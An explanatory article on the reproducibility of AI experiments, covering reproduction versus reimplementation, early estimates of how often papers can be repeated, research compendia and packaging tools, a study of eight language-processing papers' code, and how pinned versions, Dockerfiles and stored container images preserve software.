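# Self-contained, executable research artifacts and the reproducibility of AI experiments

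## What reproducing an AI experiment means

Reproducibility is the extent to which people who did not carry out an experiment can repeat it and reach the same finding. Most experiments in artificial intelligence (AI) research are computer programs. Researchers train a model by running a program that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model does a task well on example data. They then test the model on examples kept out of training and publish the scores in a paper, usually in a table beside the scores of older methods. Researchers rely on these comparisons to decide which method is best, so a score that nobody can reproduce may mislead those who build on it.

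The published results of an AI experiment depend on much more than its code, and even released code often fails to run for other people. These problems make AI experiments hard to repeat, though they ought to be easier to repeat than laboratory procedures because nobody has to grow cells or calibrate an instrument.

### One experiment, from idea to table

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues reported that a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image, misread fewer handwritten digits than a dense network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. They tested both on MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison as the worked example in a review of 41 design decisions that can lead to a false conclusion.

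An experiment on recognising handwritten digits starts with data. Someone has to find writers, scan their digits and clean up the images. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, doubts that the result would necessarily stay the same if two cleaning steps, finding a digit's centre of mass and moving the digit to the middle of the frame, were swapped. The researchers then divide the images into a training set, a test set and often a validation set, on which they tune their settings. In a survey of AI conference papers cited by Gundersen and colleagues, 30% specified the test set and 16% the validation set. Datasets also disappear. Authors tend to give a web address for them, and an analysis of 14,489 web pages named in paper abstracts found that the median life of such a page was 9.3 years.

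LeCun and colleagues shared the images but no code, so anyone who wants to repeat the comparison has to build both networks from the written description. Such descriptions leave out details. For example, when a team tried to match the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, several details it needed were missing from the first AlphaGo paper. The missing detail is often a hyperparameter, a setting researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights.

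An experiment's code relies on software written by other people, called its dependencies. For example, a digit classifier that uses PyTorch, a popular neural network library, for its matrix arithmetic has PyTorch as a dependency. Switching to another library, or to another version of the same one, can change the score. The documentation for Keras, another neural network library, once misstated how Keras set a network's starting weights, and because of that error, results obtained with Keras did not reproduce in PyTorch.

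Hardware itself can change an experiment's result. Most training runs use graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the sum, and the rounding errors accumulate over a long run. Nagarajan and colleagues had a program that gave the same result every time on one GPU, and a different but equally consistent result on another.

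The program also uses randomness on purpose, drawing the starting weights at random and shuffling the images as it trains. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and determines its sequence. If the researchers set the seed to 7, the generator produces the same sequence on every run with the same set-up, but the same seed on a different platform can produce a different result. Pham and colleagues trained a deep learning model 16 times in identical runs and got test accuracies from 9% to 99%. They also surveyed 900 people, and 84% were unsure or unaware of the variance caused by how an experiment is implemented.

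When training ends, the program can save the weights in a file called a checkpoint. Another team can use the digit network's checkpoint to score the test images without training anything.

The last computation is scoring, in which the network labels each test image and a script turns the labels into an error rate. Researchers have sometimes scored a model on its training data by mistake or let test examples leak into training, which makes the model look better than it is. The network's raw labels would settle many doubts, but only about 4% of AI studies share them, so a second team can usually compare only summaries. The researchers then choose which datasets, which older methods and how many runs to include in the results table. If their own method had a lucky random seed or more tuning than the other methods, the ranking can be wrong even when every number in the table is correct.

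### Reproduction and reimplementation

Another team can check such a table in two ways. It can re-run the experiment with the authors' materials, which is called reproduction, or write its own code from the paper's description, which is called reimplementation. In both cases, the team then compares the results. Outsiders can only reimplement the 1998 digit experiment, because there is no published code.

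A successful reproduction shows that the published materials produce the published number. It doesn't show that the materials do what the paper describes, since a bug in the scoring script will give the same wrong number twice. A successful reimplementation is better evidence for the idea itself, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction. The paper may have left out a step, the second team may have made a mistake, or the original result may have been a fluke, and the failure alone isn't enough to determine which.

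Authors do not agree on what "reproduced" and "replicated" mean. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that puts badges on papers whose results outsiders have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020 to match other sciences. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "Results Reproduced" means that an independent group obtained the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means that the group obtained it with artifacts it developed completely independently. Research artifacts are the code, data, model weights, scripts, documentation and description of the software behind a study. ACM did not change the badges it had already awarded, so a "Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Reproduced" badge has meant since May 2020.

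In the older vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is the precision of measurements taken under the same conditions, and reproducibility is their precision when conditions such as the place, the operator or the instrument change. In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) applies these definitions to language-processing research and concludes that reproducibility belongs to a set of measurements under stated conditions and comes in degrees. On this view, the question "is this paper reproducible?" has no yes-or-no answer until somebody lists which conditions stayed the same and which changed.

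Usage in AI papers is looser than either. Belz, Agarwal, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, complained of "a bewildering range of closely related terms", often with conflicting meanings. Gundersen does not distinguish between reproducibility and replication. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) subtitled *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* "A Replication Study", although they ran the original authors' code wherever they could find it, which would be reproduction under ACM's current rules. It is therefore safer to check whose code a study ran than to rely on its label.

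### Four levels of sharing

How a second team can try to reproduce an experiment depends on what the original authors release. Gundersen sorts these attempts into four types by the materials the second team uses, and he and his colleagues have kept the scheme in later work.

| Type | What the authors share | What the second team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | paper | code and data |
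| R2 Code | paper and code | data |
| R3 Data | paper and data | code |
| R4 Experiment | paper, code and data | a computer and a working software set-up |

A modern attempt to repeat the 1998 digit comparison is type R3. R4 corresponds to reproduction, and R1 and R3 to reimplementation. R2 falls between them, since the authors' code runs on data that someone else gathered.

*State of the Art*, an earlier paper by the same group (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), uses the opposite numbering. In that paper, R1 is a re-run with the same code and data, R2 uses new code on the same data, and R3 uses new code on new data. Readers comparing the two papers have to convert the labels.

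The table is not ordered by merit. Gundersen argues that sharing more makes a result easier to repeat, while sharing less makes a successful repeat more telling, because a finding that holds up with new code and new data does not depend on one program or one dataset. Rerunning the same program on the same hardware is still useful, because if it fails to produce the printed number, readers have learned something important with very little effort. Gundersen disagrees, writing that the second person merely "pushes a button", which in his view has little if any value. An R4 release also lets a critic change one part of an experiment and leave the rest alone, which Gundersen himself gives as an argument for openness.

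Real papers do not fit neatly into these categories. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues assigned a paper to R4 if they could find the data and the method's code for at least one of its experiments, so they sometimes had to write missing parts in their R4 attempts. If a paper's code was available only as a compiled program, which people cannot read, they counted the paper as having no code.

### Packing up the software

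Even R4 is incomplete, because text, code and data do not include the libraries, the operating system or the hardware, all of which can change a score. Gundersen and Kjensmo described an ideal that would fill this gap, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs in the cloud and already contains the data, programs, source code and documentation. They conceded that the upkeep might make it impractical.

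A container image is a lighter option. It stores a program with its libraries and system files, and runs in isolation on another machine. An image that holds the digit classifier, Python and PyTorch can run on a laptop without Python or PyTorch installed. Container software builds the image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. For the digit classifier, the Dockerfile needs only a few lines to start from a bare Linux system, install Python and PyTorch, and copy in the training script.

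A person or a coding agent can unpack the artifact. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a task. If asked to regenerate the digit table, the agent might open the instructions, install a missing library, start the training script and compare the new error rates with the old ones.

### Two early estimates

Two figures from the late 2010s, 63.5% and 26%, recur in discussions of how much AI research other people can repeat, but they measure different things.

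The higher figure comes from Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without using the authors' code. He counted a paper as a success if his own program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, with some looser tests for awkward cases. Of the 255 papers, 162 passed. Raff calls a paper that can be reimplemented in this way "independently reproducible".

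Raff also wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues misreport this as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after contact with the authors, but the higher rate covers only the papers whose authors replied. The rate was 46% across all 50 papers and about 68% across the 205 whose authors he did not contact. Presumably Raff wrote mostly when he was stuck, so the contacted papers were harder. A reply may have supplied the missing detail, but he concedes that it may also have made him more motivated to keep going.

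There are reasons to think 63.5% overstates how reproducible AI papers are. Raff made every attempt himself, most of them for a software library he was building, and he began with common methods for which lecture notes and other guides existed. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues add that each method he implemented would have made the next one easier. His exclusion rule probably also raised the figure, because he dropped any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding, which would remove cases where he gave up and checked the code. However, he had no success with any of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster, and a better-equipped team might have reproduced some. The study does establish that the written description is a frequent point of failure. Raff recalls ambiguous notation, omitted steps and missing hyperparameters as the usual obstacles, and says he rarely suspected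 a false result, though one paper took him four and a half years, on and off.

Gundersen and Kjensmo assessed how well AI papers document their experiments, without re-running any. They read 400 papers from the 2013 to 2016 editions of two leading AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, and checked the 325 empirical ones against a list of 16 items. Five items concerned the method, four the data and seven the experiment. On average, a paper documented 26% of the method items; the average was 25% with the data items included and 24% with all three groups. No paper documented all five method items. A paper got credit for its research question or objective only if it was stated explicitly, so a paper whose aim was obvious could still score zero on that item.

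The 26% is therefore the average share of checklist items that papers covered, not the share of papers that are reproducible. Raff nevertheless compared it directly with his 63.5%, and Gundersen's later paper with Cappelen also presents it as an estimate of reproducibility. The 2018 paper contributed to the confusion by concluding that documentation practices made most results irreproducible.

Raff's data allow a partial test of whether such checklists predict successful reproduction. Specifying hyperparameters seems to matter, since he reproduced 72% of the papers that did so and 38% of those that did not. The effect of pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm in code-like steps, was less clear. He reproduced 40% of papers with terse, high-level steps and 73% of papers with no pseudocode. Public data, a stated hardware model and released code made no significant difference. The result for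 code is expected, because Raff deliberately did not look at it. Both studies therefore leave open how often a stranger who runs the authors' code gets the authors' numbers.

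## The proposal to publish whole experiments as runnable packages

One proposed remedy for released code that will not run is to publish the whole experiment as a package that works on other people's computers. Researchers at Stanford were already doing this for seismology and statistics in the early 1990s. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, argued for doing the same in AI after trying to run the code behind eight recent papers on language processing.

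### Reproducible documents and compendia

In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford began to merge its scientific programs with its word-processing software. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) describes the result, a CD-ROM of research reports with buttons in the figure captions. Pressing a button recomputed the figure from its data, parameters and programs. The disc held the data, source code, plotting software and typesetting program, along with ready-to-run programs for several brands of workstation. The group could not include licensed software, so readers still needed their own Unix system and compilers.

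Claerbout and Karrenbach also proposed a test of reproducibility that a clerk could carry out. The clerk deletes every figure labelled reproducible, checks for any left over, runs the command that rebuilds them, and looks for them in the document. Their group, the Stanford Exploration Project, could not package everything. In 1995 it counted 483 result files in a report and three textbooks, and rated 276 as easily reproducible, 21 as conditionally reproducible and 186 as not reproducible. In an earlier report, most of the figures that readers could not rebuild were line drawings, but some came from a parallel computer or from work at other sites.

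In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, the statisticians Buckheit and Donoho (1995) turned Claerbout's view into the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". The scholarship, they wrote, is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. Their package, WaveLab, contained more than 700 files of programs, data, documentation and scripts for wavelet analysis, a way of breaking a signal into short waves. It had a folder for each article the group published, with scripts that regenerated the article's figures. WaveLab ran inside Matlab, a commercial program, so it was not fully self-contained either.

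The two Stanford groups disagreed about how much effort a reproducible document takes. Claerbout and Karrenbach thought it took little more than a paper one, and they trained the other 14 members of their group in a one-hour session. Buckheit and Donoho replied that this "grossly understates" the effort, because researchers have to organise their experiments for publication long before they write an article. They still thought the effort worthwhile, since it reduces sloppiness and self-delusion. In one of their cautionary tales, authors left the parameters out of a paper because they had forgotten which ones produced its best picture.

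Gentleman and Temple Lang (2004), in *Statistical Analyses and Reproducible Research*, called such a package a research compendium. It holds the text, code and data of an analysis and is also used to distribute and update them. Gentleman (2004), in *Reproducible Research*, built one around part of a well-known study that classified cancers from gene activity. The compendium is an ordinary package for R, a programming language for statistics. Its main document contains the commands that draw each plot where the plot belongs, and processing the document runs the commands and inserts their output.

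Gentleman found the simpler option of putting data and scripts on a website inadequate because each author arranges the files differently, so the reader has to work out which steps produced which figure. He also acknowledged that a compendium is not an independent implementation.

### Tools for packaging an experiment

Authors who assemble a package by hand can easily forget a file. *ReproZip* (Rampin, Chirigati and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that assembles the package automatically. The author runs the experiment once on a Linux computer while ReproZip records the program's calls to the operating system. From this record, ReproZip gathers the programs, libraries and data files that the run needed and puts them in one file. A reader can unpack that file on Linux, or on Windows or a Mac using a virtual machine. A script that the author didn't run during the recording would be missing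 from the package.

*CodaLab Worksheets for Reproducible, Executable Papers* (Liang and Viegas, 2015) presented an online platform to machine learning researchers. Its basic unit is the bundle, a file or folder that nobody can change once it is created. CodaLab's documentation uses a digit classifier as an example. The user uploads the training script as one bundle and the MNIST images as another, then gives a command that uses both. CodaLab runs the command in a container, saves the output as a new bundle, and records which bundles it came from. A reader can therefore trace a score in a paper back to the raw data. According to Microsoft, ACL 2016, a leading conference on computational linguistics, encouraged authors to submit their software through CodaLab.

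*Reproducing Machine Learning Research on Binder* (2018) describes Binder, a tool that works from a code repository the author has already put online. It builds a container from the repository's configuration files and gives the reader an interactive version of the code. Authors have almost nothing extra to do, but the result depends on how complete their configuration files are.

Code Ocean, a commercial platform, packages an experiment as a "compute capsule". Code Ocean's *What is a compute capsule?* defines the capsule as code, optional data and a description of the operating system and libraries, with a container image and its Dockerfile at the core. Its later *Key Concepts* adds the results to the definition. Cambridge University Press tells its authors that Code Ocean staff work with them before a capsule goes public to ensure that it is self-contained and has no obvious files missing.

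Fursin (2020), in *Collective Knowledge*, objects to relying on containers. Having taken part in reproducibility studies of more than 100 computer science papers, he argues that container software "hides the software chaos rather than solving it". He considers a container a good way to share a stable release, but says it does not help researchers use a method with other data or on other hardware. His own framework, Collective Knowledge, splits a project into components, each with a machine-readable description. A program's description might list TensorFlow, a neural network library, as a requirement, in any version from 1.13.1 to 2.0.0. The framework searches the user's computer for a suitable copy and installs one if it finds none.

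Collective Knowledge also keeps download addresses in shared records outside the individual projects. When the Eigen mathematics library moved to another hosting site, a correction to the shared record fixed the address for every project that used the library. But this flexibility makes exact reproduction harder, because two people who run the same project may get different versions of a library, and so different scores. Fursin's design suits people who want to reuse a method, while a stored container image is better for checking a published number.

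### The study of eight language-processing papers

Arvan and colleagues first measured how many papers came with code. Among nearly 16,000 papers that five language-processing conferences had published since 2016, the share with code had risen over time. It was highest at EMNLP, ACL and NAACL, the three conferences whose instructions to authors stressed reproducibility. The team concluded that such instructions lead more authors to release code, but the comparison is only suggestive because the conferences may differ in other ways.

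Arvan extended the count in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Open Science* (2024), and found that more than half of papers at those three conferences and at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had code links. He counted a paper if its text, excluding the references, contained the address of GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code. This method can also count papers that only link to somebody else's tool, and it doesn't check whether the code works.

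To find out whether released code works, Arvan and colleagues randomly picked eight papers from EMNLP 2021. The conference had more than 1,300 papers, and they chose from the 723 that linked to a code repository. They spent a similar, limited amount of time and computing power on each paper, following the authors' instructions and repairing what they could. When they got stuck, they posted a question on the paper's GitHub page or emailed the first author, and usually did both. They began posting four to five months before their own final deadline and sent the emails 45 days before it.

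They got results from two of the eight papers. The table shows where each attempt ended. Its last column gives a judgement, based on the team's account, of whether a container image of the authors' working set-up would have removed the obstacle.

| Subject of the paper | Instructions, dependency list and scripts | Where the attempt ended | Would an image have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual sentence representations | All present | Crash after about an hour | Unclear |
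| Problems in dialog models | All missing | No way to tell which files to run | No |
| Semantic parsing across languages | All present | Essential file no longer online | Only if it contained the file |
| Text classification from keywords | All present | Bug in the handling of GPUs | No |
| ReasonBERT, a model for reasoning over text | All present | Results obtained | Not needed |
| StreamHover, summaries of livestreams | All present | Scoring program would not install | Yes |
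| ValNorm, a measure of bias in word meanings | All missing | No way to tell which functions to run | No |
| Labels and written explanations | All present | Results obtained with shortened training | Not needed |

The 25% is a rough estimate, because with only eight papers a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. The team acknowledged that their lack of expertise in some topics may have contributed to the failures, and that more time might have turned some failures into successes. But they counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results, even if those were far from the published ones. One version of ReasonBERT scored 5.81 on a question-answering test, against 33.2 in the paper. That version beat another model, SpanBERT, in the published table but lost to it in the re-run. The team attributed the differences to the small dataset and the effect of the random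 seed, and counted the paper as a success.

Six of the eight releases had instructions, a list of dependencies, and scripts for training and evaluation, yet four of those six failed. Both releases that lacked these materials also failed. Conference checklists ask authors for these materials, so a paper can satisfy a checklist even if its code doesn't run.

### Which failures a container would have cured

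StreamHover is the clearest case for a container. The team trained the model without trouble, but the final step needed ROUGE, a program that scores a summary by its overlap with summaries written by people. The code called ROUGE through a Python package named pyrouge. The web page with the installation instructions no longer existed, nobody had updated pyrouge for more than three years, and the team could not get it working even with instructions from elsewhere. They offered to help the authors switch to a newer scoring package but got no reply. The authors presumably had a working copy of ROUGE when they wrote the paper, and an image of their set-up would have included it.

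The semantic parsing paper, about turning sentences in several languages into formal statements of their meaning, depended on a file of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). The file had disappeared from the university web page that hosted it. A container image would have solved this problem only if the authors had copied the file into it, because a script that downloaded the file would also have failed. The team also suspected that the authors had not released the scripts that prepared the dataset, and a container could not supply those.

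A research artifact should be both executable and self-contained. An executable artifact comes with commands that run the experiments and produce the reported results. A self-contained artifact includes everything it needs, so it doesn't depend on outside files, links or services. A script that downloads its data is executable but not self-contained, so it may run on the day of publication and fail a year later.

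Arvan and colleagues also list the text classification paper among those that depended on outside resources, because its authors had left out a dependency. The team easily fixed that, but a bug then stopped them by making the program combine data held on two different devices, such as the main processor and a GPU. An image would have contained the same bug. After an email, the authors supplied a fix, and other users reported that it seemed to work, but the team had no time left to test it. If the fix works, three of the eight papers would run, the third because its authors replied and not because of any packaging.

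The code for the paper on multilingual sentence representations contained several syntax errors that stopped it from running, so the authors had probably not run exactly the files they released. The team corrected the errors easily, but the program then crashed after about an hour. The authors answered the follow-up email but had not found a solution by October 2022. An image might have prevented the crash if a different library version caused it, but not if the released files were wrong. The authors would at least have found the syntax errors if they had run their release from start to finish in a clean container.

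A container would not have helped with the dialog paper or ValNorm. The ValNorm release was a Python script of functions, and the team could not work out which function belonged to which experiment. Packaging the script in a container image would not have resolved this. Neither research group answered the team's messages.

By this count, an image alone would have fixed one of the six failures and might have fixed two more. Arvan and colleagues published a self-contained environment for each of the eight papers, but for the papers that failed, the environment only reproduces the error.

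### What a complete artifact contains

Arvan and colleagues want authors to release much more than an image. They use "artifact" in a narrow sense, to mean a self-contained package with everything needed to reproduce a paper's results. The table lists the parts they ask for, using the 1998 digit experiment as an example.

| Part of the artifact | In the digit experiment |
|---|---|
| Source code | Programs that define and train both networks |
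| Build scripts | Commands that prepare the programs to run |
| Run scripts | A command for each experiment in the paper |
| Input data | The scanned digits, already split into training and test sets |
| The authors' experimental data | The label each network gave to each test image |
| Processing scripts | A program that turns the labels into the table of error rates |
| Self-contained environment | A container image or virtual machine with Python and PyTorch installed |
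| Small experiment | A few minutes of training on a fraction of the images, to check that everything works |
| Documentation | An explanation of which command produces which number |

A second team can use the authors' experimental data to check the scoring separately from the training. The list does not include checkpoints, although the ML Code Completeness Checklist, which Arvan and colleagues cite, includes trained models.

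One of the team's four recommendations is that authors include small-scale experiments, like those in the ReasonBERT release that trained in minutes on ordinary equipment. The paper on labels and written explanations had none. Its instructions specified 200 passes through the training data, which exceeded the team's computing budget, so they made one pass and got 87.72% accuracy, compared with the published 90.52%.

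They also ask for an explicit, documented script for each result in the paper, which would have addressed the failures of ValNorm and the dialog paper. They found that even authors who released scripts organised them in many different ways and often left the order of the steps unclear. Gentleman had made the same complaint about scripts on websites 18 years earlier.

Their remaining recommendations are that authors release executable, self-contained artifacts, and that conferences require and evaluate these instead of source code. They argue that a list of exact versions is not enough because those versions may break or disappear. They want somebody to run each artifact at the time of publication, as committees at some programming-language and systems conferences already do. Authors are easier to reach then. Only two of the six groups whose code had failed replied to the team, and only one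 of the two had a fix.

Arvan and colleagues concede that some authors cannot comply. Medical datasets often contain private information that nobody may release, and researchers with slow internet connections may struggle to upload gigabytes of data. The team expects packaging to reduce authors' work near a deadline and the support they give afterwards, but did not measure either effect. They tell researchers who worry about the extra work that reproducibility is a fundamental part of strong research.

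The study's eight cases show that released code often fails and suggest several reasons, but the team did not test whether its recommendations would help. To do so, it would have needed to give other researchers packaged and unpackaged versions of the same experiments and compare how often each group succeeded. The study therefore does not show how many more papers' code would run if every author followed the recommendations.

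Arvan's thesis adds the case of Nisioi and colleagues, who built two versions of a system that rewrites sentences in simpler English. They released training code, evaluation code, trained models, instructions and a Dockerfile, but no container image. Years later, Arvan could not rebuild the image from the Dockerfile because most of the software it specified was obsolete. Ubuntu 14.04, the operating system, had lost support in 2019, and active development of Torch7, the neural network library, had ended in 2017. He switched to another image that already included Torch7, but Torch7 did not support the newest GPUs. Getting the project to run took more time than any other part of the work.

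After that, the release proved very useful. Arvan scored the output files that Nisioi and colleagues had saved and got exactly the published figures. He also read the code and found that one version of the system, which was supposed to start from pretrained word embeddings, used embeddings made entirely of zeros. By his analysis, the two versions were essentially the same system, although the paper gave them different scores. Nisioi and colleagues confirmed two other bugs he reported but had not replied about this one when he finished the thesis. A stored image would have spared Arvan the hours he spent on obsolete software, but it would have contained the same bug, which he found only by reading the code.

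## How pinned versions and containers preserve software

Authors can record an experiment's software in several ways, from a bare list of package names to a copy of an entire computer. With the weaker methods, a later reader has to download most of the software again from servers run by other people, who may have changed or deleted it. Arvan ran into this problem when he tried to build an image from a Dockerfile that was several years old.

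A small example shows what pinned versions and containers each preserve. Suppose an author trains a digit classifier in October 2023 with Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.1.0, the newest PyTorch at the time, and a reader tries to run it in December 2026.

### Lists of packages and versions

The project comes with a requirements file, which is a list of packages for pip, Python's installer. It has three lines:

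```
torch
torchvision
numpy
```

Torchvision is PyTorch's image library, and NumPy handles arrays of numbers. The file records no versions, so pip installs the newest releases that suit the reader's computer. If the training script uses `np.float_`, an old NumPy name for a type of number, it now crashes because NumPy 2 removed that name. *RepoRescue* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair old libraries, gives this as an example of working code that breaks when the software around it changes.

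Other changes are harder to notice because they produce no error message. Until 2024, torchvision did not smooth an image held in an array when shrinking it, unless the script turned smoothing on. It now smooths by default, so a script that shrinks the digits as arrays without choosing a setting will train on slightly different images in 2026 and may produce a different error rate.

Many authors don't even list the names of the packages their code needs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites two earlier bulk studies of published code. In one, more than 90% of Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its output and explanatory text, did not document their external dependencies. In the other, only 25% of the R files in Harvard's Dataverse archive ran on the first attempt. Authors may not know what to list. Keahey, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain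 in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* that authors who work on a machine somebody else configured may be unaware of critical details.

Packaging tools can't fully make up for missing information. Costa, Barbosa and Cunha (2025), in *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility*, tried to run 38 published experiments from several fields with eight such tools, including ReproZip, Binder and Code Ocean. They got 18 (47%) to run with at least one tool. That rate slightly understates the tools' success, because nine of the 38 were libraries, editor plug-ins, a questionnaire or a missing repository, and had no result to reproduce. But only 24 of the 36 releases they examined fully described their software environment, and the team had already left out experiments that needed special hardware.

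Pinning means recording the exact version of every dependency. The author of the digit project can start by adding version numbers:

```
torch==2.1.0
torchvision==0.16.0
numpy==1.26.0
```

Now pip installs these versions or stops with an error. If the author pinned only the first two, pip would install a current NumPy, and PyTorch 2.1.0 could not exchange arrays with it because that release was compiled for NumPy 1.

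The file still omits the packages that PyTorch and torchvision need, such as Pillow, which torchvision uses to read images, so pip picks recent versions of them. The file also omits the Python version. PyTorch 2.1.0 has no release for Python 3.13, so pip cannot install it for a reader who has that version of Python.

A lock file closes the first gap. A tool such as pip-compile works out every package that the project needs, directly or indirectly, and writes them all down with their versions. It can also add hashes. An entry then looks like this, with the 64 characters of the hash cut short:

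```
pillow==10.0.1 \
    --hash=sha256:d72e...
```

A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing a single byte changes the hash. If a downloaded file's hash doesn't match the one in the lock file, pip won't install it, so nobody can swap the file without the reader noticing. But the hash doesn't help if the publisher has deleted the file. A pip lock file also leaves out Python itself, the compiler and the operating system's libraries. A lock file made on a Mac will lack the Nvidia packages that PyTorch needs on Linux, so installation there will fail.

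### Why a Dockerfile is not an image

A Dockerfile covers the operating system and Python as well. The digit project could use this one:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
WORKDIR /app
COPY . .
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y gcc
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
RUN python download_mnist.py
CMD ["python", "/app/train.py"]
```

Docker, the most widely used container software, builds the image by carrying out these lines in order. The Dockerfile contains none of the software. Four of its seven lines download something from the internet, and each can give a different result in 2026.

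The `FROM` line downloads a base image with Linux and Python already installed. Its name ends in a tag, `3.11-slim`, which works like a movable label. When the maintainers update the image, they attach the same tag to the new version, so the reader starts from different Linux files than the author did. The author can prevent this by adding the image's digest, which is a hash of that particular image:

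```
FROM python:3.11-slim@sha256:5be4...
```

The `apt-get` line installs a compiler from the servers of Debian, the Linux distribution inside the base image. The author could pin the compiler's version too, but Debian's main servers usually drop a version once a newer one replaces it. The pinned line would then fail, whereas the unpinned line would still install some compiler. The `pip` line has all the problems of the requirements file, and the download line works only if the dataset stays at the same address.

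Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, use the term "environment decay" for failures that occur because other people retire base images, remove old packages or move downloads, even though the author's code and Dockerfile stay the same.

Pinning only part of a Dockerfile can cause a build to fail. *Dockerfile Flakiness* (Shabani, Alian and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that specified an old base image for the Go programming language. The build eventually failed because that version of Go was incompatible with the project's dependencies, and moving to a newer base image fixed it. Another Dockerfile in the paper, with nothing pinned, started from the latest version of Alpine, a small Linux system, and stopped building when Alpine began to block pip from installing packages into the system's own copy of Python.

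### How often old builds still work

Several teams have rebuilt old Dockerfiles in bulk. Cito and colleagues rebuilt 560 for a 2017 study, and 34% failed. But Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) point out in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* that nobody knew whether the failed files had ever worked. The same objection applies to the first stage of the study by Shabani and colleagues, in which 55% of 18,055 Dockerfiles failed.

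Their second stage, which avoids the problem, took the 8,132 Dockerfiles that did build and rebuilt them about once a week from April to December 2023. After setting aside faults in Docker's servers and in the projects' own code, the team found that 798 of them (9.8%) failed at least once for reasons it traced to the build's environment. Some of these failures were temporary, such as a lost connection to a server.

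Malka and colleagues tested builds after a longer gap. They collected 5,298 Docker builds from the logs of GitHub's automated build service, all of which had succeeded between July and October 2023 and had settings they could recreate. Less than two years later, they repeated each build in a fresh virtual machine, and 3,836 (72%) succeeded. Missing base images explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures.

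Many of the successful builds contained different software. For 1,096 of them, the team could compare the packages in the new image with those in the image published in 2023.

| What the rebuilt image had to match | Images that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every package, at exactly the same version | 70 | 6% |
| Every package, ignoring changes after the second number of the version | 271 | 25% |
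| Every package, ignoring changes after the first number | 406 | 37% |
| Every package, at any version | 573 | 52% |

In half of these images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. So a successful build of the digit project's Dockerfile is weak evidence that the reader has the same software the author used.

Malka and colleagues also found that Dockerfiles that followed common advice, such as pinning versions and deleting temporary files, did only slightly better. Following the advice explained about 5% of the variation in whether a build succeeded and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. The test may understate the benefit of pinning, because the tool that checked for it mostly reads the Dockerfile itself. A project that keeps its exact versions in a separate requirements file would look unpinned. Dockerfiles written by experts for Docker's official images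 did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building. The team doesn't claim that its percentages hold for other collections and expects them to fall as the files age.

Nourry and Higo ran a harder test on 14,159 past builds from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds unusual input to open-source programs to find crashes. Each program had built and run when OSS-Fuzz recorded its crash. To pass, it had to build again and show the recorded behaviour on the same input, but 69.7% of the cases failed. Of the 4,513 failures with detailed logs, 71% fell into 161 groups of similar failures, because one download that is no longer available can break many unrelated projects.

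The strictest test of a build's reproducibility is whether running it twice produces byte-for-byte identical images. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects whose Dockerfiles had changed in 2024. Of these, 1,123 had a Dockerfile that built, and Solarin built each one twice with the same version of Docker. Only 30 (2.7%) gave identical images, and another 209 did after Solarin standardised the timestamps. Many of the remaining differences were in system logs and caches, which would rarely affect an experiment's score. The differences matter more for security, because they prevent readers from using hashes to confirm that a published image came from its published Dockerfile.

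### Stored images and virtual machines

The author of the digit project can avoid these rebuilding problems by saving the image itself. Two commands build it and write it to a file:

```
docker build -t digits:paper .
docker save digits:paper -o digits.tar
```

In 2026 the reader loads this file with `docker load -i digits.tar` and starts training with `docker run digits:paper`. Docker downloads nothing, because the file already holds Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.1.0, Pillow, the compiler and the images of digits. The reader doesn't need Debian or PyTorch's developers to still offer those versions.

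Stored images also have drawbacks. An image with PyTorch and its GPU libraries is usually several gigabytes. It consists mostly of compiled files, which people can't easily read, so it is hard to check how the author built them or whether they contain anything malicious. Changing one library inside an image is awkward without the Dockerfile. An image normally suits one type of processor, so a laptop with a different type has to emulate it, which is slow. The image also relies on the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, and on its GPU driver.

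Somebody also has to keep the image file. Malka and colleagues found upload addresses for 3,620 of their 2023 images, but 2,079 of those images were no longer accessible. Most authors upload images to a registry, a server for sharing images, and registries routinely delete them. An archive that promises long-term storage is safer. Online platforms can also disappear. Whole Tale, one of the eight tools that Costa and colleagues tested, became unavailable during their study.

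If an author publishes both the image and its Dockerfile, the reader can run the image to check a number and use the Dockerfile to see or change the setup.

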